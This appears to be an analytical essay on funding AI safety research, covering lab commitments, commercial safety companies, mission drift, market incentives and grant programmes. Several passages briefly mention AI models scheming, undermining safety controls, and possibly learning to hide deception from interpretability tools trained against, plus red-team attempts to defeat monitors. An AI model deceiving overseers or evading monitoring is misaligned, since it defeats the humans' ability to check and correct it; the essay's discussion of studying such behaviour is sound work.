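Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX recently agreed to hire auditors for a different purpose. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, they promised to monitor their models and let outsiders assess their safety controls. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

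| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will be ready | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

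None of these deadlines comes with a research budget or a share of compute. A company could meet the first by giving a few existing employees a new title, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are also voluntary. They could still help, because an auditor already inside a company to check its safety controls could check its compute accounts at little extra cost if the government or the company's board asked.

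OpenAI could have made a smaller but much firmer promise in 2023. It could have pledged 3 per cent of all the compute it used each quarter to a defined list of alignment research, with the amount adjusted for chip quality and checked by an auditor who reported to the board. It could also have agreed to give any shortfall to independent safety groups in the next quarter. Those groups would then have had a contract and a reason to complain if the compute didn't arrive.

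## Requirements that safety work pay its own way

An independent safety group needs continuing funding, though it doesn't have to compete with product teams for chips. Some funders want the programme to continue after they eventually leave, so they set a sustainability target for replacing their money with other income. The group then has to divide its staff between research and the work that earns this income.

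### How funders set the target

A funder can shrink its grant each year. A $2 million grant might fall by $500,000 a year, so the recipient has to replace a quarter of it in the second year and all of it by the fifth. A funder can also require a certain amount of revenue, such as $1 million in sales, before it renews the grant, or ask for a business plan and judge whether it is believable. Investors often set no schedule, but they expect the company to become valuable enough for them to sell their shares at a profit.

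In AI safety, ARIA's cancelled award required a plan for lasting income, and several organisations have taken investors' money. Incubators can also require a commercial structure from the start. Luthien, a small safety organisation, changed from a non-profit to a company in 2026 partly because its incubator, Seldon Lab, accepts only for-profits. Luthien also found grants too slow, and was still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

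No published AI safety grant appears to shrink over time or set a revenue goal, and both conditions are familiar mainly from other fields. The American government tried a shrinking grant with its Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The original 1988 law ended federal money for each centre after six years, but Congress removed that limit in 1998. This illustrates a problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described, in which a recipient that does useful work has good reason to doubt that the funder will let it close.

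### What it takes to replace $2 million

Suppose a team of eight researchers costs $2 million a year and lives entirely on a grant. The funder leaves, and the team decides to sell software that monitors AI systems. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after the costs of building, selling and supporting the software, it needs annual sales of

$2 million ÷ 0.30 = about $6.7 million.

The remaining $4.7 million pays for the commercial side. If all of it went on staff at the same $250,000 each, the organisation would have about 19 people serving customers and eight doing research. This split depends heavily on the organisation's profit margin.

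| Kept from each dollar of sales | Sales needed | Commercial costs | Commercial staff those costs would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $20 million | $18 million | 72 |
| 30 cents | $6.7 million | $4.7 million | 19 |
| 50 cents | $4 million | $2 million | 8 |
| 70 cents | $2.9 million | $0.9 million | 3 |

Software that customers can use without much help may eventually reach the bottom rows. Testing one model at a time, where the main cost is experts' time, is more likely to stay near the top.

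The team has to hire most of these people before sales come in, so it needs extra money at the start, when the grant may already be shrinking. It also needs 67 contracts at $100,000 each to bring in $6.7 million, and there are far fewer than 67 large AI developers. Most of the buyers would have to be ordinary businesses, whose worries about AI may be quite different from the ones that led the team to start.

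Customers will also want to talk to the researchers. If each researcher spends one day a week on sales calls and support, eight people do as much research as 6.4 would full-time. Making up the lost time takes two more researchers, which costs $500,000 and raises the sales needed to $8.3 million.

Relying on income from sales is also riskier for the research than it looks from the average figure. If sales come in 20 per cent below target, at $5.3 million, after the team has committed to $4.7 million of commercial costs, only about $0.7 million is left for research, two-thirds less than planned.

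The effect on the choice of projects is harder to see from the accounts. A team with $500,000 might have to choose between studying an important question that no customer has asked about and building a feature that will bring back $600,000 within a year. Building the feature looks better even for the research, because next year the team could pay for the study and have $100,000 left over. But next year there will probably be another feature, and the same argument will apply. If the team accepts the argument every time, it will postpone the study indefinitely without ever deciding against it.

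### Three organisations that sell safety work

Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic funding. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and tests was growing and that it would be hard for a non-profit to meet. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a product team separate from its research. Philanthropy would still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

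Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and can stop them from doing things such as leaking secrets. According to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher processes trillions of tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Apollo still publishes research on monitoring. *From Research to Product* includes a study of how well 16 language models judge the severity of agents' misbehaviour, and accounts of Apollo's attempts to defeat monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. All of this is useful to outsiders, and most of it presumably helps Watcher too.

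The rest of Apollo's research has become less commercial. The organisation was known for testing current models for scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks these tests second, behind more basic research on whether and how scheming will arise in future models. A developer can use a test of its current model straight away, so a company that cared only about sales would probably have put those tests first. Four months is a short time to judge by, though, and the philanthropic money may have made the shift possible.

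Goodfire has always been a company and has raised far more. It sells interpretability, and its first product, Ember, let researchers inspect and adjust the concepts inside two openly available models. When Ember launched in December 2024, Goodfire promised to release the underlying tools. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million Series A, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing our $50M Series A*). It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners.

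Goodfire kept publishing research after it received the new money. It lists 17 pieces of research in the four months from 11 February 2026, compared with four in the same months of 2025, and labels nine of the 17 as fundamental research. Some of the applied work is on genetics and materials and has little to do with safety. In October a Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, published an essay on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. With newer AI tools, he found that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, also quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks it will be hard to guarantee that such explanations are complete.

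The purpose of Goodfire's tools has changed. Its current product, Silico, is for companies that train models, and Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises stronger predictions and better results from less data, as well as help finding faults. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns. For example, if the training data is mathematics written in a pirate's voice, the developer could let the model learn the mathematics but not the voice.

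Critics think this could make models harder to check. If a developer trains a model until a tool no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest or may have learned to deceive in a way the tool misses. A reply to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that choosing what to learn does not help, because the pressure moves to the parts of the model that nobody understands. McGrath answers that the detector in Goodfire's work on false statements still worked after long training, and that a developer could train with one set of tools and test with another. He accepts that these solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.

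McGrath's scientific reason for this shift is that success in training gives interpretability researchers something they can measure. The shift could also be commercially motivated mission drift, since customers pay more readily for a better model than for an explanation of the one they have. The public evidence is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

Satisfying investors can require far more sales than replacing a grant, as Goodfire's valuation shows. Suppose its latest investors hope to triple their money, and that buyers will one day pay ten times annual sales for the company. Goodfire would then need to be worth $3.75 billion and have annual sales of $375 million, about 56 times what the team of eight needed.

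Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 with venture capital, narrowed its work the most. Connor Leahy, its co-founder and chief executive at the time, wrote in *Conjecture* (Leahy, 2024) that the company had spent two years trying interpretability and many other approaches, most of which failed. The company then focused entirely on one approach, cognitive emulation, which breaks a task into small steps that software can perform reliably and people can check. Leahy called it "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and said the company was already working on it with its first enterprise customers.

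The product, which Conjecture's *Tactics* presents as a way to build dependable automations, is still recognisably about control. Leahy acknowledged that it addresses only part of the alignment problem. Conjecture seems to publish little research now, since the newest article listed on its site dates from December 2024. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk. Conjecture's narrower focus may have been a response to customers or just the normal result of finding that most ideas didn't work.

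### The case for selling safety work

The most obvious argument for requiring safety work to pay its own way is the amount of money investors can provide. Goodfire raised nearly as much in a single round in February 2026 as Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in all of 2025. Most of those investors would probably not have given that money to a safety charity, so it adds to the total funding for safety work.

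Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, makes the fullest case for safety work that pays its own way in *The case for AGI safety products*. He expects that safety organisations could soon spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated research, and guesses that venture capitalists will on average provide such sums faster than philanthropists. Speed is a weaker argument than it was, because Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million in 12 days. The size of the sums is a stronger one, because few philanthropies could support several organisations at that scale.

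Selling safety tools can also get research into use. A company doesn't need to believe in catastrophic risk to buy a tool that stops a coding agent from deleting its database, and once the tool is in place, the supplier can add checks for rarer and more serious failures. The supplier also sees how agents fail in real work, which a research group would find hard to reproduce, and finds out if nobody wants its product. A grant-funded team can spend years on a method that no developer would adopt, as long as the same few grantmakers keep funding it.

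Relying on a few grantmakers is risky. An organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving may have to close if that funding ends, while one with 67 equal customers loses 1.5 per cent of its sales when one leaves. The benefit is smaller for a company that sells mainly to AI developers, because it still depends on a few customers, and they are the companies it may need to criticise.

Some buyers clearly exist. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and Anthropic, had millions of dollars in annual revenue when it raised $80 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025). Alice (2026) announced that it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue and worked with eight of the ten leading model developers. Alice built its business over nearly a decade of tracking fraud and extremism on large online platforms, so its revenue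 is better evidence of demand for security than for research on models with hidden goals.

A sceptic might say that if safety work is profitable, ordinary companies will do it, and people who care about the mission should work on something else. Hobbhahn replies that the market might take years to appear without them, and that a company with no theory of future dangers would react to accidents instead of preventing them. He thinks safety could become a very large industry, and compares it to computer security, which he estimates at 5 to 10 per cent of IT spending.

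Hobbhahn acknowledges that the case for having customers fund safety research depends on the assumption that what a company learns from making current AI safer will carry over to much more capable systems. If it doesn't, customers are paying for a distraction from the right research. He is fairly confident that lessons from monitoring will carry over, but says this has not yet been verified in practice. He also says that theoretical work and most governance work don't suit a company at all.

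Hobbhahn describes how a safety company could get "pulled sideways". It might begin by selling safety tests to developers, find that they will pay more for capability tests or training environments, and end up helping them build stronger models. He also worries about his own reasoning, because someone can argue for almost any such decision by saying that the extra income will help safety later. One reader of the essay did argue this, saying that founders should build whatever sells, then return to safety with more money and a larger team.

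### Evidence from lenders and social enterprises

There are too few commercial safety organisations to show how often they drift from their mission, but charities and social enterprises have a longer record of trying to support themselves. *Should Nonprofits Seek Profits?* (Foster and Bradach, 2005) reports a survey of American non-profits that had received philanthropic money to start businesses. Seventy-one per cent said the business was unprofitable, and 24 per cent said it made a profit. Half of those claiming a profit had not fully counted indirect costs, such as managers' time. If a safety team is given a target for supporting itself financially, the most likely result may be a failed product that has distracted several researchers from their work.

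The best evidence on mission drift comes from microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people. Many donors expected microfinance lenders to cover their own costs eventually. A large loan costs little more to administer than a small one, so a lender under financial pressure has a reason to move to richer customers, who borrow more. Researchers therefore often use average loan size as a sign of drift.

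*Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) compared 346 lenders that together had nearly 18 million borrowers. Relative to local incomes, the typical loan from a commercial microfinance bank was more than four times as large as one from a non-profit. About half of the typical bank's borrowers were women, compared with 85 per cent at the typical non-profit. Commercial lenders therefore serve different people, but they may have done so from the beginning.

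To find drift, researchers have to follow the same lenders over time. Mersland and Strøm (2010) did this in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, using 11 years of data from lenders in many countries. Average loan size did not rise across the industry, and lenders did not move towards cities. But lenders that made more profit per customer, or had higher costs, tended to make larger loans. Mersland and Strøm advised lenders to become more efficient, since a lender with low costs can afford to make small loans.

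An earlier study by Cull and his co-authors, of 124 lenders in 49 countries, also had mixed results. Lenders that made small loans were not less profitable on average, but those that lent to individuals tended to serve fewer poor people and women as they grew larger. None of these studies assigned financial pressure at random, and loan size is an imperfect measure because it can rise when a lender's existing customers become more prosperous, which would be a success.

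In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) studied a type of organisation closer to a safety company, French social enterprises that employ long-term unemployed people and have to sell what those people produce. Using data from 2003 to 2007, they found that enterprises whose founders put the social mission first did better at getting people into jobs. These enterprises were also less productive, which offset part of the benefit and left a cost that somebody had to cover.

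This research suggests that drift is a real risk but far from inevitable. It is probably harder to notice in AI safety than in microfinance, where a lender can quickly calculate its average loan, because a safety company has no standard measure of whether its research still addresses serious risks. A reasonable start would be the share of researchers' time spent on questions no customer has paid for, though none of the three companies appears to publish this figure.

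### Safeguards inside the organisation

Apollo, Goodfire and Luthien are public benefit corporations. This status protects directors who turn down profitable work for the sake of the mission, but it rarely forces them to turn it down. When OpenAI (2025) announced its own change to this status, it wrote that such a company "has to consider" both its shareholders' interests and its mission. In Delaware, where Luthien is registered, only shareholders can sue over a failure to consider both, and they generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally end the status. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) dates xAI's change to a benefit corporation to April 2023, and CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024.

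Rules about who sits on the board can do more. Apollo reserves the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, holds the first of these two seats. Apollo has three directors now and may later have six, so mission directors will have a third of the votes at either size. They can see what the company is doing and object, but they can't block a decision unless other directors agree or they get a veto.

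Luthien's charter also allows for a mission director, but the founders have postponed appointing one and set no deadline. For now they rely on their own shares, which carry seven votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founders keep control as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, who face the same temptations as anyone else with a large stake.

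Restricted grants address the cause more directly, because they pay for research that customers won't. The funder has to make sure it isn't paying to develop the company's next product. Apollo addressed a related problem when it changed form by hiring an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from its non-profit and paying that price. A funder of new research could ask for open publication instead, so that the public benefits even if the company does too.

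Hobbhahn also suggests funding a team for six months to find out whether its research would sell. The money would become a donation if the team became a non-profit, or convert into shares if it became a company. This would avoid setting a revenue goal before anyone knows whether there are buyers. But if the funder hopes for shares, the team may feel some pressure to conclude that buyers exist.

Separate budgets keep product deadlines from pulling researchers off their work. Case studies by Battilana and colleagues lend some support to this separation. The enterprises that coped best gave social and commercial work to different groups and held regular meetings where the groups argued out the trade-offs. Similarly, half of Apollo's monitoring team does research, the other half builds the product, and each uses the other's results.

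A separate budget is much less useful if the research gets only what is left after commercial costs. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent fall in sales cut that remainder from $2 million to $0.7 million. If the company had promised research 30 per cent of sales instead, the researchers would have received $1.6 million. The company would have had to find the extra $0.9 million or so from reserves it had already built up or cuts elsewhere. Investors may resist such a promise, which is a good reason to make it before they invest.

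Requiring researchers to publish lets outsiders see whether the research has changed, but customers often want the work kept secret. Apollo's latest agreement with OpenAI is an attempt at a compromise. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine safety controls, and Apollo will publish two independent reports. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can have confidential data and some of the evidence removed, but can't suppress a conclusion just because it is unfavourable.

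A reader may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to check how it knows. The duty is still stronger than a general intention to publish, because it covers the results a customer would most like to hide. Apollo has published an awkward answer before. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 the company declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company with 67 customers could risk doing that more often than one with three.

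## Which safety research conditional money favours and which it leaves out

A safety company can turn down an occasional customer, but it can't support itself with research that no customer wants. Milestones narrow the choice of research differently, because a team needs something to show when the next payment is due. Two factors therefore largely predict which safety research will attract conditional money: whether anyone can measure its progress within a grant period, and whether a company gains from the result.

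| | A company gains from the result | Companies gain little |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress is measurable within a year or two** | Preventing harmful outputs; monitoring agents that write code | Testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon; devices that verify how a data centre uses its chips |
| **Progress is hard to measure** | Interpretability of large models; supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors | Alignment theory; new designs for AI that would be safe from the start |

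Funding tied to milestones favours research in the top row of the table, while investors and sustainability targets favour the left-hand column. Work on preventing harmful outputs suits both kinds of funding, but alignment theory, the mathematical study of when a system would reliably do what people intend, suits neither. Researchers can rarely promise a proof by a certain date, even though a proof is easy to check once it exists.

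People disagree about some of these placements. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which calls for a funder separate from developers, lists tests of dangerous capabilities among the research that developers already favour. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites reports that developers rushed such tests or ran them only after releasing the model. Both could be right, since a developer gains from publishing a test result but loses if the test delays a release.

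Interpretability could go in almost any of the four groups. Goodfire's investors clearly expect companies to pay for it, but the appeal for independent funding lists interpretability of small models among the areas developers neglect. Researchers can also count how many neurons they have explained, but they can't measure how much of the model's dangerous behaviour the explanations cover.

Research can also move between groups. Since the Hugging Face breach, developers have had a clearer commercial reason to pay for monitoring and containment.

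### What customers will pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of the safety work that companies pay for themselves. In it, a provider rents its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the reputational damage and any penalty, and the provider bears neither.

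The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add safety training with its own data before it competes for customers. A safer model saves the agencies money, and the provider has a reason to invest because it can take part of that saving through a higher fee.

In the model, the accident costs that training can reduce are proportional to *b* ÷ *N*^*β*. Here *N* is the useful safety data behind an agency's chatbot, *b* is how costly accidents are, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces them. An agency wants to add data until the next unit costs more than it saves, which gives it a target of

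*N* = (*βbA* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

where *λ* is the price of a unit of data and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. The agency pays only for the gap between this target and what the provider has supplied. If the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, each agency adds 60. If the provider supplies 60, each agency adds 40, and the chatbots are no safer than before.

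Competition between agencies affects their investment in two opposite ways. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency usually invests more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But a crowded market leaves each agency with fewer sales to protect, and so less reason to invest. In one example, the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the data halves these accident costs. Each agency's target is then 1.3 times the level that would maximise combined profit if there are two agencies, and 1.9 times if there are five. However, the target itself is 20 per cent lower with five agencies than with two.

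The provider tends to invest too little in training because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half of the gain through a flat subscription and needs four times as much data to make its training twice as useful. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

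Tsoy also worked out what a regulator could do about this.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum standard | Safety rises only if the standard is above the customers' own target | A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market |
| A minimum standard for customers' finished products | Safety rises if the standard is above what customers would have chosen | Customers may stop using AI |
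| Higher fines for accidents | Safety rises | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to customers | Safety rises while customers still do their own training | The regulator has to find the money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Safety rises once customers have stopped doing their own training | The regulator has to find the money |

A philanthropy that pays for a developer's ordinary safety training is in the same position as a regulator that subsidises the developer. If the developer's customers still do their own safety training, the gift may only save those customers money.

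Moving existing liability from the customers to the provider changes nothing in the model, because the provider recovers the cost through its fees. New liability encourages safety work by making each accident more expensive, but it also weakens that incentive by making the business less profitable, which leaves the provider with less profit to protect.

These results are theoretical, with no data from real companies, and Tsoy assumed that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model covers common errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare includes companies' profits and buyers' gains from the products. Tsoy adds the harm that accidents do to consumers only in an appendix, and leaves out people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI model made easier.

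### Rare disasters and shared discoveries

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks competition rewards some safety work quite well. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, so a developer that solves the problem can expect to win business. A precaution against a disaster that may never happen brings no comparable advantage, and a start-up under pressure to grow may not survive long enough to benefit from it.

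As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question's examples included biased decisions by AI, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence for this because it records researchers' opinions about priorities, not companies' spending.

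The economic argument is stronger. It rests on spillovers, which are benefits that go to people who did not pay for them. A new safety method might cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but any one that paid for it alone would lose $6 million while its competitors copied the result. If the method had only a one-in-four chance of working, the combined expected gain would fall to $5 million and even a joint project would lose money on average, though the benefits to everyone else could still make it well worth funding.

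The problem is worst for exploratory research, where someone has to pay most of the cost before anyone knows whether the idea works. Trout contrasts this with small improvements to established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have refined these methods extensively, presumably because doing so improves their products.

Public grants are the usual remedy for spillovers. Trout also suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. The developers would then share both the cost of safety research and its benefits. American nuclear operators have a similar insurer, which uses the findings of an industry safety body when it sets premiums. But Trout concedes that an insurer wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products it insures. Research on those would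 still need grants.

### Paying for work a company would have done anyway

When a philanthropy pays a non-profit $5 million for a tool that stops AI agents from leaking passwords, a developer that had planned to build the same tool can use the free one and spend its own $5 million on a larger model. This displacement resembles the earlier problem with restricted grants, except that the money never enters the developer's accounts. Proponents of the displacement argument conclude that funders should avoid work that a developer would probably produce within a few months.

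The argument assumes that the developer would have done the work about as soon and as well, that it can use the outside version, and that it will move the money it saves away from safety. These assumptions may hold only in part. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer would have built the tool, and it would move 70 per cent of the savings out of safety, the grant adds

$5 million × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = $2.9 million

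of safety work. A project that no company would have funded adds the full $5 million. The funder should still choose the tool if a dollar of work on it is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as a dollar spent on the neglected project. Displacement is therefore a reason to discount commercially useful work, but not to rule it out.

The savings are too small relative to a large developer's budget to speed up AI much. The main harm from displacement is probably that the neglected project goes unfunded.

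One good reply to the displacement argument is that a tool that arrives six months early protects people for those six months. Outside researchers can also publish their work, which helps developers that would never have built the tool themselves. And some work loses value if the developer does it. Outsiders have less reason to trust a company's tests of its own model, however thorough, than independent tests.

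A more controversial version of the argument is that small, visible failures persuade companies and governments to take AI risks seriously, so research that prevents only those failures may do little for safety in the long run. A funder that acted on this would accept harm it could have prevented, in the hope of a political response it can't predict. That seems a poor reason to turn down a useful project, though the argument adds to the case for work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

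Funders can try to screen for displacement when they choose projects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The condition is sensible, but applicants can only vouch for their own plans. A university team may truthfully say that it can't do a project without the grant, while a developer is doing much the same project without publicising it.

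### What the developers' own fund bought

The AI Safety Fund, the pooled industry fund described earlier, is evidence of what developers will pay outsiders to study. Its four corporate backers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The first grant round began in April 2024.

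*The case for independent AI safety funding* said the fund focused mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The next calls for proposals, in late 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants from these calls, worth more than $5 million in total and chosen from over 100 proposals.

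Judging by their titles, seven of the 11 projects measure what models can do or how easily people can misuse them. They include a benchmark for AI-designed experiments and a comparison of people doing cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. Two more projects build detectors, one for scheming by AI agents and one for biological threats. The last two study how to keep groups of AI agents in check. None of the 11 is obviously about alignment theory.

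This fits the prediction that conditional money favours measurable work, but the calls restricted the subjects before anyone judged a proposal. The list therefore doesn't show whether theorists would have applied or been put off by the terms of payment. The developers also funded studies whose results they might not like, such as how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards and whether agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm.

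The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum, which is the developers' own body, now decides which bottlenecks are urgent and plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address them. The second round alone used about half of the original $10 million, so the Forum has good reason to be selective. But a team can define a narrow project only if it already knows roughly what it is looking for, so the plan excludes much exploratory research.

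### A fund that went looking for theory

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, made very different choices with money from some of the same companies. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million, and its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 per project if the whole £27 million went to them.

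Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists priority subjects ranging from theoretical ones, such as information theory and cryptography, to interpretability, benchmarks and experiments. UK AISI said it deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

Many of the projects would be hard to sell. Dirk Bergemann, whose model of staged finance appeared earlier, is working with Stephen Morris and others on how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome might be easier to predict. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced a grant for two economists to study misalignment and trust between people and AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system meant to be safe by design.

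These researchers still have to meet conditions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the project pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. If a team can't finish, funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). But acceptable outputs include papers, code and simulations, and the institute said it had no preference between theory and experiment. A theorist can therefore agree to deliver a paper on what the team tried, without promising that the idea will work.

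The portfolio is good evidence that milestone payments can fund theory if the funder asks for it and accepts reports as milestones. The comparison with the AI Safety Fund suggests that the wording of the call matters at least as much as the payment terms, but the comparison is loose because the two funds differed in purpose and size.

The portfolio cannot show what researchers left out of their proposals. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six months to two years for others, so some applicants may have replaced their most ambitious idea with one they could finish in time. It is also too early to tell whether the funded work will make any AI system safer, or how much of it would have gone ahead with other money.

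### Three possible remedies

Donors have less opportunity to favour research that suits them if an independent body chooses the projects. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its money and enough for 12 average projects. The company says the contribution gave it no say in selection. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders should explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This is close to what the critics of industry funding want.

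The independence had limits. A panel separate from the staff who helped applicants assessed the full proposals, but the guidance also let each funder in the coalition score them by its own criteria. Some funders backed particular projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, says the research organisation CIFAR funded the projects of four Canadian researchers through its own programme. For-profit applicants could also receive venture capital in exchange for shares, which again raises the question of what will sell.

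An independent panel does not remove the preference for measurable work. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to show that their plans were feasible and would produce clear outputs, and they had to consider the needs of industry or regulators. A panel may also worry whether a large donor will contribute again, but the donor would reduce that pressure by committing several years of funding at the start.

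Funders can also reserve a share of their money for exploratory work. The Alignment Project's list of priorities had a similar effect, although UK AISI does not appear to have set a fixed share. To see why a reserve might help, suppose a panel gives a monitoring tool 8 out of 10 and a theory project 6. With the displacement figures used earlier, the tool adds only 58 per cent of its apparent value, so its score falls to about 4.6 and the theory project becomes the better choice.

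A panel that made this correction for every proposal wouldn't need a reserve, but it would have to guess what developers were planning. Reserving a fixed share is cruder but much easier to administer. Its main weakness is that applicants can describe ordinary work as exploratory, so the funder needs a definition and someone to apply it. The funder should also be able to carry unspent money forward, or it may fund weak theory just to use up the reserve.

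The remaining remedy is a guaranteed base, which pays a team's core costs for a set period whatever it finds. Under payment in arrears, the team has to cover its own costs until it is paid. A year-long £450,000 project costs £37,500 a month, so a team that waits a month for each payment may have to cover two months' costs, or £75,000, itself. A university can usually manage this, but a new non-profit may not be able to. UK AISI allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

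A guaranteed base would also give slow research time to produce something, but the funder could support fewer teams. With a third of the Alignment Project's £27 million, a funder could support 20 average teams for a year or guarantee ten of them two years. The guarantee would prevent it from dropping weaker teams after the first year. For theory that may be a small loss, because a one-year review would probably have a high miss rate anyway. Even with two secure years, a team may still drift towards popular topics if it expects the next funder to want them.

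The Alignment Project's researchers cannot be sure who will fund them next. UK AISI told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect a new call in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants. When their money runs out, teams that build monitoring tools can look for customers, while most of the theorists will need another grant.
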